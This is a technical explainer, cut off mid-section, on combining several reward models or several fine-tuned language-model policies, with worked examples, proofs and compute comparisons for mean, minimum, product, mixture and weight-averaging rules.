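# Combining fine-tuned policies or combining their reward estimates

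## Combining scores before training or models after it

Companies that fine-tune large language models often have several conflicting measures of which responses are good. One developer might have five reward models, networks that score each response, which were all trained on the same human judgements but make different errors. Another might have one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, which conflict when a user asks for something risky. To get a single system, either developer can combine the scores into one number per response and train one model on that number, or train one model per score and merge the models.

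Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, report that frontier developers increasingly train specialists independently from a shared checkpoint and then consolidate them into one model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two such specialists, one in reasoning and agentic tasks and one in helpfulness, safety and conversation, which the developers trained and evaluated separately before merging them.

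A *policy* is a language model treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before any reward training. A *specialist* is a policy fine-tuned on a single reward, objective or domain.

### How a score becomes a policy

Most reward models come from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and the developer fits a network $r(x, y)$ to many thousands of these picks. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability of preference:

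$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A response that scores 1 point higher than another should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher should win about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all pairs of a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$.

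Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula. A reward model that scores two responses 2 and 1 fits the data exactly as well as one that scores them 102 and 101. The offset can differ from prompt to prompt, so $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + C(x)$ fit equally well for any function $C$ of the prompt. This is harmless with one reward model, but *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that it can ruin the merged score when there are several. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them 0 and 1. If each response gets the lower of its two scores, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, so the second wins. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores does not change its fit to the data, but the minimums become 3 and 1, so the first response wins.

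Eisenstein and colleagues fix the offsets by adding a small penalty to the training loss, $\eta\,(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$, which pulls the two scores of each pair towards a sum of zero. Reward models that learn from absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, do not have this problem. Any rule that uses the spread between members needs the fix, but the mean does not, because the offsets add the same constant to the mean score of every response to a prompt.

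Given a score, the developer trains a policy to earn a high expected reward without moving far from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the new policy's own responses, a measure of how far the new distribution lies from the old one. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. They also state the exact solution, which earlier work had derived:

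$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A constant $C(x)$ cancels in $Z(x)$, so the offset that comparisons leave open has no effect on the best policy. The size of β has a large effect. Take two responses that the reference policy gives equally often and whose scores differ by 1. At β = 1 the trained policy gives the better-scoring one 2.7 times as often. At β = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000. A scoring error that looks trivial in the reward model can therefore decide nearly everything the policy does.

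### Over-optimisation, with length as the example

Training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score that model gives. True quality also rises for a while, but then often starts to fall. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) call this over-optimisation in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

Length is the standard case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that annotators choose longer responses more often than shorter ones. A network trained on those choices learns to reward length, and the policy then learns to raise its score by padding its responses. This may account for most of the effect of preference training, at least in chat. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts a 2024 result from Singhal and colleagues, who found that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the apparent improvement.

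In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a published reward model. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, the average response grew from 737 tokens to 1,993, while the win rate after a correction for length fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. On Arena-Hard-Auto, which they scored without such a correction, the same training raised the result from 66.6 to 85.8. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so the correction may not explain the whole contrast. The larger Qwen3-8B more than doubled its response length on AlpacaEval, but its corrected win rate rose slightly, from 50.2% to 53.5%, so growth in length is only a warning sign of over-optimisation.

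Reward models can differ even in the direction of their errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one that Li and colleagues used, on school mathematics problems with short and padded versions of the same correct answer. All five showed some bias related to length. An older model gave padded answers too much credit, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, gave them too little. Averaging models with opposite biases cancels part of the error, but the average will still overrate padding if every model does.

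### Rules for merging scores

A *reward ensemble* combines the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of several reward models into one. The main rules are

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{LCB}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda s.$$

The last is a *lower confidence bound*, the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues take $s$ to be the standard deviation of the members' scores and set λ = 1. Coste and colleagues use the variance and tune λ. The choice affects tuning because doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a λ that works for one set of reward models may be far off for another. When the members represent different objectives, developers usually replace the plain mean with a weighted one, $\sum_i w_i r_i$, with weights that sum to one.

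Three invented responses, each with scores from five reward models, show how far the rules can diverge.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| C | 6, 6, 6, 6, 0 | 4.8 | 0 | 2.4 |

The mean puts C first and A last. The minimum ties A and B and puts C last. The lower confidence bound puts C first and B last, even though no reward model scores B below A. Subtracting half the variance gives the same order. Coste and colleagues describe the mean as not conservative at all, since a single reward model that overrates a response can pull the policy towards it. The minimum protects against over-optimisation as long as at least one reward model does not overrate the response, but they warn that this much caution can reduce performance.

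### Rules for merging policies

On the other route the developer has specialists $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ and merges their output probabilities or their parameters. Three rules act on the probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = \sum_i w_i \pi_i, \qquad \pi_{\text{prod}} = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i}, \qquad \pi_{\min} = \frac{1}{Z'} \min_i \pi_i.$$

The *mixture* picks one specialist at random to generate each response, which makes it the easiest to run. The *product* is a weighted geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities, so a response that one specialist almost never gives becomes rare in the merged policy too. If the specialists share a reference policy and a β, the product is also the policy that training on the weighted mean reward would ideally produce. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the product one token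 at a time. The *minimum* keeps only the lowest probability that any specialist assigns to each response.

Suppose one specialist learned to be brief and another to be thorough, and each can give a short, a medium or a long answer. With equal weightings the rules give:

| Policy | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief specialist | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Thorough specialist | 5% | 25% | 70% |
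| Mixture | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Product | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Minimum | 14% | 71% | 14% |

The mixture preserves the specialists' disagreement, so the user gets an answer from one or the other at random. The minimum mostly gives the medium answer, which neither specialist gives more than a quarter of the time.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a family that includes both the mixture and the minimum. Each response is scored by the average of the $s$ lowest of its $k$ probabilities. Setting $s = k$ gives the mixture, which one unsafe member can contaminate, and setting $s = 1$ gives the minimum. The sampling procedure draws a candidate from a randomly chosen member, computes its probability under every member, and uses those probabilities to accept or reject it. After a set number of rejections, it gives no answer. If no response has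 positive probability under every member, the minimum is zero everywhere and cannot be normalised.

*Weight averaging* combines the parameters instead: $\theta = \sum_i w_i \theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ contains the parameters of specialist $i$. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) applies it to policies fine-tuned from the same starting point on different rewards. The result cannot be calculated from a table like the one above, because a network's outputs are not a linear function of its parameters.

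The remaining option is *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. A student model writes its own responses, and training pushes its probabilities for each next token towards those of a specialist. Liang and colleagues write the loss at each position as $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, where $p$ is the student's distribution and $q$ is the specialist's. They send mathematics prompts to a reasoning specialist, image prompts to a perception specialist, and so on. The Beam developers also select a teacher by type of task. Because only one specialist supervises any given response, distillation in its usual form provides no way to reconcile two specialists that would answer the same prompt differently.

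### Errors about one goal, or different goals

Reward models can disagree because they are noisy estimates of the same thing or because they are accurate estimates of different things. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that standard preference training treats conflicting labels as noisy readings of one underlying truth and annotators as interchangeable. Coste and colleagues build the same assumption into their experiment. They note that human annotators typically agree 60–75% of the time, and they imitate this by flipping a quarter of the labels at random. That seems a fair model for a question like "which summary has fewer mistakes?" But random flips misrepresent annotators who differ about politics or how blunt an assistant should be, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which kind of disagreement is present.

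How a developer built the ensemble is better evidence of why its scores disagree. The five reward models of Coste and colleagues learned from identical data and differ only in random seed, so their disagreements can't reflect differences in values. Shi and colleagues merge models specialised for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and no amount of extra data would make those three scores agree. Some cases fall in between, such as separate reward models for separate groups of annotators, each with too little data. Differing values and limited data then both cause disagreement, and their effects are hard to separate.

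The right amount of caution depends on why the scores disagree. One reward model scores response B 6 and the other four score it 1. If all five estimate the same quality, the lone 6 looks like an exploited error, and it makes sense for the lower confidence bound to mark B down. If the scores instead accurately measure the satisfaction of five people, B makes one person much happier than A does and leaves the others no worse off, yet the penalty for disagreement still rejects it. The same distinction matters when the minimum is applied to response C. If the scores are noisy estimates, the single 0 may come from the only model that detected a flaw. If they represent five people, the minimum lets one person who would lose a point block a gain of five points for each of the other four. Developers should give each person such a veto only if they intend to. Taking the minimum of policies also creates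 a veto, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that one adversarial member can force the system to give no answer.

Averaging is not neutral between goals either. In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) give the example of two programs, one of which passes the first two of three tests while the other passes only the third. Counting passes puts the first program ahead, but the results don't establish that it is better, because each program passes a test that the other fails. A weighted sum fixes how much of one requirement makes up for the loss of another. Data can help to set the weights when the scores are noisy estimates of one goal, but somebody has to choose them when the scores measure different goals.

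### What each route costs

Merging scores takes one policy training run per weighting, while merging policies takes one run per score, no matter how many weightings are tried. Shi and colleagues drew their trade-off curves for two rewards at eleven weightings, which would take eleven runs if the scores were merged and two if the policies were merged. The table gives the general pattern for $k$ scores and $m$ weightings.

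| Route | Policy training runs | Models at inference | Changing the weightings later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged scores | $m$ | One | Needs a new training run |
| Mixture | $k$ | $k$ in store, one runs per response | Free |
| Product | $k$ | All $k$ run at every token | Free |
| Minimum | $k$ | All $k$ check each candidate response | No weightings to change |
| Weight averaging | $k$ | One | Needs only a new average |
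| Distillation | $k$, plus a distillation run per weighting | One | Needs a new distillation run |

Reward models add compute on both routes. Coste and colleagues consider the addition modest, because fine-tuning several copies of an existing network takes far less compute than pretraining a larger one. Ensembles whose members come from separate pretraining runs, which Eisenstein and colleagues also built, take much more. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several ways to reduce the overhead: one shared network with several scoring heads, small low-rank adapters on a common base, or a single reward model that averages the parameters of several. After policy training, the developer no longer needs the reward models unless the system uses *best-of-n*, which samples $n$ responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest merged score. Every reward model then has to run at inference. Coste and colleagues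 used $n$ up to 12,500 for 1,000 prompts, and generating and scoring the responses took about 700 GPU hours.

The main drawback of the product is that it requires holding several policies in memory. Shi and colleagues reduce this by storing each specialist as a low-rank adapter on one base model. Their method requires specialists to share a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, and weight averaging also requires the same architecture and starting point. Merging scores has none of these requirements, since reward models of any design can each contribute a number. But if a developer finds a faulty reward model after training, they can immediately drop its specialist from a product or weight average, whereas a policy trained on the merged score has to be retrained.

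If the developer needs only one weighting, combining scores before training takes fewer runs than combining models after it. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports the GPU hours for training a 4-billion-parameter model in five domains. The specialists took 4,782 hours for mathematics, 6,404 for coding, 1,141 for science, 1,180 for instruction following and 2,271 for agentic tasks. Distilling them into one student took another 1,452, for a total of about 17,230. One joint run on all five domains reached comparable scores in 10,051 hours, or 58% of that total. The saving came from a shorter schedule, since the joint run had 1,000 training steps and the five specialists had 400 each, or 2,000 in all. The joint run used more GPU time per step, about 10 hours compared with an average of about 8 for the specialists.

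## Which combining rules give the same policy

Unless combining policies and combining reward estimates give the same policy, we can't choose between them on compute alone. In theory, training on the mean reward gives the same policy as taking the product of the specialist policies. Training on the minimum reward and taking the minimum of the specialist policies give the same policy only by coincidence.

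The algebra below treats a whole response as one choice from a list. Language models generate responses one token at a time, which complicates some of these results (see the next section).

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is sound, B exploits a flaw in the first reward model, and C exploits a flaw in the second. The reference policy produces each with probability 1/3, and β = 1.

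| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward, $r_1$ | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Second reward, $r_2$ | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| First specialist, $\pi_1$ | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 |
| Second specialist, $\pi_2$ | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.844 |

Each specialist has learned its own reward model's exploit and gives the sound answer only 11% of the time.

### The product is the policy for the mean reward

The specialists in the table come from the closed form that the previous section stated without proof. For a fixed prompt, the training objective is

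$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The proof in *Learning When to Think* (2026) adds a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\big(\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + 1\big) + \nu = 0.$$

Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ gives $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating and normalising then gives

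$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

For the first reward model, $Z_1 = (e^1 + e^3 + e^0)/3 \approx 7.93$. The second has the same three scores in a different order, so $Z_2$ is also 7.93.

Putting this solution back into the objective gives a second useful formula:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

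KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Any other policy has a lower objective value, by β times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

Now take specialists that are optimal for $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and multiply them together with weights $w_i$:

$$\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i} = \prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{Z_i}\right)^{w_i} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\sum_i w_i}\, \exp\!\big(\sum_i w_i r_i / \beta\big)}{\prod_i Z_i^{w_i}}.$$

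The weights sum to one, so the reference policy appears to the first power. The denominator is the same for every response, so it cancels when the product is normalised. The result is the optimal policy for the reward $\sum_i w_i r_i$.

In the example, the mean reward is (1, 1.5, 1.5), and the policy trained on it is (0.233, 0.384, 0.384). Multiplying the specialists' probabilities and taking square roots gives 0.114 for A and 0.188 each for B and C. Dividing by their total, 0.491, gives the same policy. A product of specialists therefore protects against exploits exactly as well as averaging the scores does. That protection is weak here, because each exploit (B or C) is still more likely than the sound answer (A).

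### What the equivalence needs

The derivation assumes that the specialists share a reference policy, that they share a β, and that each is exactly optimal for its reward.

Using a different reference for each specialist changes the equivalence least. The product then contains $\prod_i \pi_{\text{ref},i}^{w_i}$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the resulting policy is the exact optimum when the penalty is the weighted average of the divergences from all the references. The developer still gets the policy for the mean reward, but under a penalty they may not have intended. A response also gets zero probability if any reference gives it zero probability.

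Weights that don't sum to one need a correction. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, write the general formula as

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\sum_i w_i} \prod_i \pi_i^{w_i}.$$

A developer who wants the sum of two rewards rather than their mean therefore has to compute $\pi_1 \pi_2 / \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Leaving out the division counts the reference policy twice and favours responses that were common before reward training.

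If the specialists have different values of β, one with a smaller β moves further from the reference policy for the same scores, so it has more influence on the product. If the second specialist in the example had β = 0.5, the equal-weight product would be (0.154, 0.154, 0.691), and the second exploit would dominate. Making each weight proportional to the intended weight times that specialist's β corrects for this.

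That correction requires knowing the effective β, which isn't always the number in the training configuration, because some training methods discard the scale of the reward. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, normalises the scores within each group of responses to a prompt, and direct preference optimisation uses only which of two responses scored higher. Under these methods, doubling every score has little or no effect, when it should have the same effect as halving β. Hamidieh and colleagues found that policies trained this way on a merged reward moved about as far from the reference as a single specialist did. The product of the specialists moved less because their changes partly cancelled, so the researchers scaled up the combined change. Across their experiments, mostly with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, merged specialists recovered most of the reward gained by training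 directly on the merged reward. The remaining error was often comparable to the difference between two runs of the same training.

Exact optimality is harder to check. Yamashita and colleagues note that any policy is exactly optimal for its implicit reward $\beta \log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so in one sense every specialist meets the requirement. The product is therefore always the optimal policy for the mean of the implicit rewards, but it is an open question how closely these match the rewards the developer intended.

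Shi and colleagues prove that if every specialist's log-probability for every response is within $L$ of the ideal one, and both the actual and the ideal specialists are within $C$ of the reference in KL divergence, the product falls short of the optimum by at most $2e^C L$. But training doesn't guarantee the first condition. It mostly corrects responses that the policy gives often, so a specialist can be very wrong about a rare response and still do almost as well on its own objective.

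Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, show how much this can matter. Their construction works with the following numbers:

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal specialist 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Ideal specialist 2 | 1% | 99% | 0.0001% |
| Actual specialist 1 | 99% | 0.0001% | 1% |
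| Actual specialist 2 | 0.0001% | 99% | 1% |
| Product of the ideal specialists | 50% | 50% | 0.0005% |
| Product of the actual specialists | 8% | 8% | 83% |

Each actual specialist has only swapped the probabilities of two rare responses, and loses 0.09β on its own objective. Yet the product gives the third response 83% of the time, because it is the only one that both specialists give more than once in a million tries. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that no merging rule can rule out such failures if it uses only the policies, the weights, the reference and β, however close each specialist is to optimal on average. They also prove that the damage is limited if the product never gives a response much more often than the specialists do, but in the table it gives the third response 83 times as often.

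### The minimum depends on where each reward is centred

The same substitution for the minimum of policies gives, before normalisation,

$$\min_i \pi_i = \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp\!\Big(\min_i \big(r_i/\beta - \log Z_i\big)\Big).$$

Training on the minimum reward gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(\min_i r_i/\beta)$. Taking the minimum of the fine-tuned policies differs only in that $\log Z_i$ is subtracted from each $r_i/\beta$ before the minimum is taken. These constants cancel in a product of policies but not in a minimum, where they affect which member is lowest.

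In the example $Z_1 = Z_2$, so subtracting the constant or omitting it makes no difference, and the two rules agree. The minimum reward is (1, 0, 0), and both rules give the policy (0.576, 0.212, 0.212), which now favours the sound answer.

Now add 2 to every score in $r_2$, making it (3, 2, 5), a shift that comparison data can't reveal. The second specialist stays the same, because $\log Z_2$ also rises by 2 and cancels the shift. The product, the mixture and the minimum of the policies therefore don't change, and neither does the policy for the mean reward. But the minimum reward becomes (1, 2, 0), and the policy trained on it becomes (0.245, 0.665, 0.090). This policy gives exploit B about two thirds of the time, because the second reward model's score for B, which sets the minimum for that response, has risen from 0 to 2.

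The lower confidence bound has the same weakness. With two members, the standard deviation is half the gap between their scores, so the mean minus one standard deviation is

$$\frac{r_1 + r_2}{2} - \frac{|r_1 - r_2|}{2} = \min(r_1, r_2).$$

With two members, the bound moves steadily from the mean to the minimum as λ rises from 0 to 1. This holds only if the standard deviation is computed by dividing by $k$. Dividing by $k-1$ gives a larger standard deviation, which puts the bound at λ = 1 below both scores whenever they differ. With three or more members, the bound at λ = 1 can lie on either side of the minimum, as responses B and C show in the previous section's table of five reward models.

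Merging policies thus removes the arbitrary offset, but it centres the scores on $\beta \log Z_i$. This is a soft maximum of the scores, so one extreme score can raise it and lower the centred scores of all other responses. Suppose $r_2$ for exploit C rises from 3 to 6 and the other scores keep their original values. The second specialist becomes (0.007, 0.002, 0.991), so it almost never gives the sound answer, A, while the first specialist still gives C 4% of the time. The minimum of the policies is now (0.131, 0.048, 0.821), which gives C a higher probability than the product does (0.736). The minimum reward is still (1, 0, 0), which favours A.

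A developer who merges scores can choose another centre. Hamidieh and colleagues subtract each reward's average over the sampled responses to a prompt, though they do so to estimate weights for a product. Subtracting each reward's average over the three responses here, before taking the minimum, gives (0.422, 0.155, 0.422). Comparison data doesn't determine which centre is right, so a developer who uses any minimum rule has to assume one.

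### The mixture is a soft maximum

Write $a_i = r_i/\beta - \log Z_i$ for a re-centred score, which is the same thing as $\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Each way of merging policies then amounts to a way of merging these scores, followed by multiplying $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by the exponential of the result and normalising. For the original example:

| Policy rule | Merged score | Score of A | Score of B and C | Resulting policy |
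|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min_i a_i$ | −1.07 | −2.07 | (0.576, 0.212, 0.212) |
| Product | $\sum_i w_i a_i$ | −1.07 | −0.57 | (0.233, 0.384, 0.384) |
| Mixture | $\log \sum_i w_i e^{a_i}$ | −1.07 | 0.28 | (0.114, 0.443, 0.443) |

The merged score for the mixture is a soft maximum. With two equally weighted members, it is never more than $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ below the higher score. As β shrinks, the gaps between scores grow and that 0.69 matters less, so the mixture behaves increasingly like a policy trained on the highest re-centred reward. It therefore protects poorly against reward models that err in different directions, since a response can get a high merged score when only one of them overrates it.

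A minimum is never above a mean, and a mean is never above this soft maximum. So for every response, before normalisation,

$$\min_i \pi_i \;\le\; \prod_i \pi_i^{w_i} \;\le\; \sum_i w_i \pi_i.$$

*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) places the minimum, the product and the mixture on one scale. For equal weights, it uses the power mean $\big(\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i^{\,q}\big)^{1/q}$, which is the minimum at $q = -\infty$, the product in the limit $q = 0$, and the mixture at $q = 1$. The mean rises with $q$ wherever the policies assign different probabilities. The family of rules behind consensus sampling, by Kalai and colleagues, also runs from the minimum to the mixture, but the policies in between are different.

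Normalisation does not preserve this order. All three rules give A a weight of 0.114 before normalisation, but the totals they are divided by are 0.198, 0.491 and 1, so A ends up most likely under the minimum. The minimum is cautious because it shrinks the weight of every response on which the specialists disagree, and normalisation then scales up the weight that remains. This helps if the specialists agree on good responses.

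Razafindralambo and colleagues also prove that for $q$ between 0 and 1, the merged log-probability of every response is at least the average of the members' log-probabilities. The guarantee fails outside that range, and for negative $q$ it fails where the members disagree. For example, the brief and thorough specialists from the previous section give the short answer 70% and 5% of the time, a geometric mean of 19%. The product gives it 30% of the time, but the minimum only 14%. If the short answer is right, the minimum scores worse on log-probability than a specialist picked at random does on average.

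### Two directions of KL divergence

The product and the mixture can also both be derived by looking for one policy that is close to all the specialists in KL divergence. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so measuring it in one direction gives the product and measuring it in the other gives the mixture.

Take first the divergence of the merged policy π from each specialist. Expanding the logarithms and collecting terms gives

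$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prod}}) - \log Z_{\text{prod}},$$

where $Z_{\text{prod}}$ is the total of the product before normalisation. Only the first term depends on π, and it is zero when π is the product. In the example the remaining term is $-\log 0.491 \approx 0.71$, the smallest average divergence that any policy can reach.

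This is another form of the equivalence with the mean reward. A policy falls short of the best possible value on objective $i$ by $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$, so the product is the policy with the smallest weighted average shortfall. Kurennoy and colleagues point out that the product minimises the average divergence however the specialists were trained, but the divergence corresponds to a shortfall in reward only if the specialists are optimal.

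In the other direction, the part of $\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi)$ that depends on π is

$$-\sum_y \Big(\sum_i w_i \pi_i(y)\Big) \log \pi(y).$$

This is the cross-entropy between the mixture and π, and it is smallest when π equals the mixture. The smallest average divergence is now 0.44. Using the wrong rule raises the average divergence by the same amount in either direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{mix}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prod}})$, which is only about 0.05 in the example. By these measures the two policies are nearly interchangeable, but one gives the sound answer twice as often as the other, so average divergence is a poor guide to which responses are good.

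The first direction averages over the merged policy's own responses, so it heavily penalises responses that at least one specialist almost never gives. The second averages over the specialists' responses and penalises leaving out any of those responses. Razafindralambo and colleagues compare the product to a logical AND and the mixture to a logical OR.

Developers can also choose a direction without realising it when they choose a training method. Fine-tuning one model on responses sampled from every specialist minimises the second kind of divergence, so the target is the mixture. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation uses the first kind. If several teachers supervised the same response, the weighted loss would pull the student's next-token probabilities towards the product of theirs.

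### Other penalties, and when merging is impossible

Shi and colleagues extend the equivalence beyond KL divergence. They consider penalties of the form $\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$. The usual KL penalty is the case $f(t) = t \log t$. Under suitable conditions on $f$, each optimal specialist satisfies

$$f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right) = \frac{r_i}{\beta} - c_i,$$

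where $c_i$ is the same for every response to the prompt. The derivative $f'$ therefore turns a specialist's probabilities back into its reward, up to a constant. Averaging the recovered rewards and inverting $f'$ gives the policy for the weighted mean reward:

$$\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot (f')^{-1}\!\Big(\sum_i w_i\, f'\!\big(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - c\Big).$$

For the KL penalty, $f'$ is a logarithm plus a constant, so the formula reduces to the product. For the reversed penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the formula becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}} / \big(c + \sum_i w_i \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_i\big)$. So even if the goal is always the mean reward, the correct way to merge policies trained on different rewards depends on the penalty each specialist was trained with.

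The constant $c$ is also harder to remove with the reversed penalty, because it sits inside the denominator, whereas with KL it factors out and normalising removes it. On the A, B, C example the full formula gives (0.242, 0.379, 0.379), the same policy that this penalty produces for the mean reward. Dropping $c$ and rescaling gives a different policy, (0.284, 0.358, 0.358), which is a harmonic mean of the specialists. One can solve for $c$ numerically when there are three responses, but a language model has far too many. Shi and colleagues avoid this by looking instead for the single response that is most probable under the reference policy among those whose merged reward clears some threshold. They prove that the formula without $c$ finds it. Their method therefore gives one best response per prompt, not a distribution over responses.

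The merging formula works only for penalties whose $f'$ falls without limit as a response's probability approaches zero, a property that makes $f$ a barrier function. Forward and reverse KL divergence have this property, but total variation and chi-squared divergence don't. Without it, an optimal specialist can give many responses a probability of exactly zero, so its probabilities can't be used to tell how bad each of those responses was. Shi and colleagues prove that any algorithm given only the reference, the specialists and the weights can then fall short of the best policy by an arbitrarily large amount.

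Their illustration uses no penalty at all:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second reward | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first specialist always gives response 1 and the second always gives response 2. The best compromise is response 4. If the scores of responses 3 and 4 were swapped, the best compromise would be response 3, but both specialists would stay the same. A developer therefore can't tell from the specialists which response is the best compromise, but can find it immediately by merging the rewards.

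A KL penalty solves this in theory. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, each specialist gives response 4 about 0.7% of the time and response 3 about 0.005% of the time. The product turns that difference into a 98% probability for response 4. Merging policies is most fragile when the best compromise is a response that no specialist would normally give, because the result then depends on both specialists getting the ratio between two rare responses right. The counterexample from Kurennoy and colleagues shows what happens when they don't.

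Shi and colleagues also examine weight averaging, which the formulas above don't cover. They prove that for the KL penalty and most of the alternatives, there are networks and rewards for which no weighted average of the specialists' parameters gives the optimal policy. Even when some average does, its weights may differ from those the developer wants to give the rewards. In one case, weight averaging is exactly equivalent to applying the product token by token. If the specialists differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters averages their logits, the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities.

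Averaging the weights of two attention layers can fail even when the layers behave identically. An attention layer compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of a query matrix and a key matrix, so flipping the sign of both matrices does not change its behaviour. But an equal average of the original and flipped layers sets both matrices to zero, so the averaged layer can no longer compare tokens. Fine-tuning from a shared starting point is unlikely to flip signs like this, so the example is weak evidence of how often averaging fails in practice.

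## Why combining models token by token changes the result

The previous section treated a response as one choice from a list. A language model actually writes a response one token at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Nobody can list every possible response, so practical decoders apply the product rule to the next token only, rescale the results to sum to one, draw a token and repeat:

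$$q(v \mid h) = \frac{1}{z(h)} \prod_i \pi_i(v \mid h)^{w_i}, \qquad z(h) = \sum_v \prod_i \pi_i(v \mid h)^{w_i}.$$

Here $h$ is the prompt plus the text so far, and $v$ is a candidate token. This *local product* usually differs from the product over whole responses, which matches the policy for the mean reward. They differ because the decoder rescales at every token instead of once at the end.

### A two-token example

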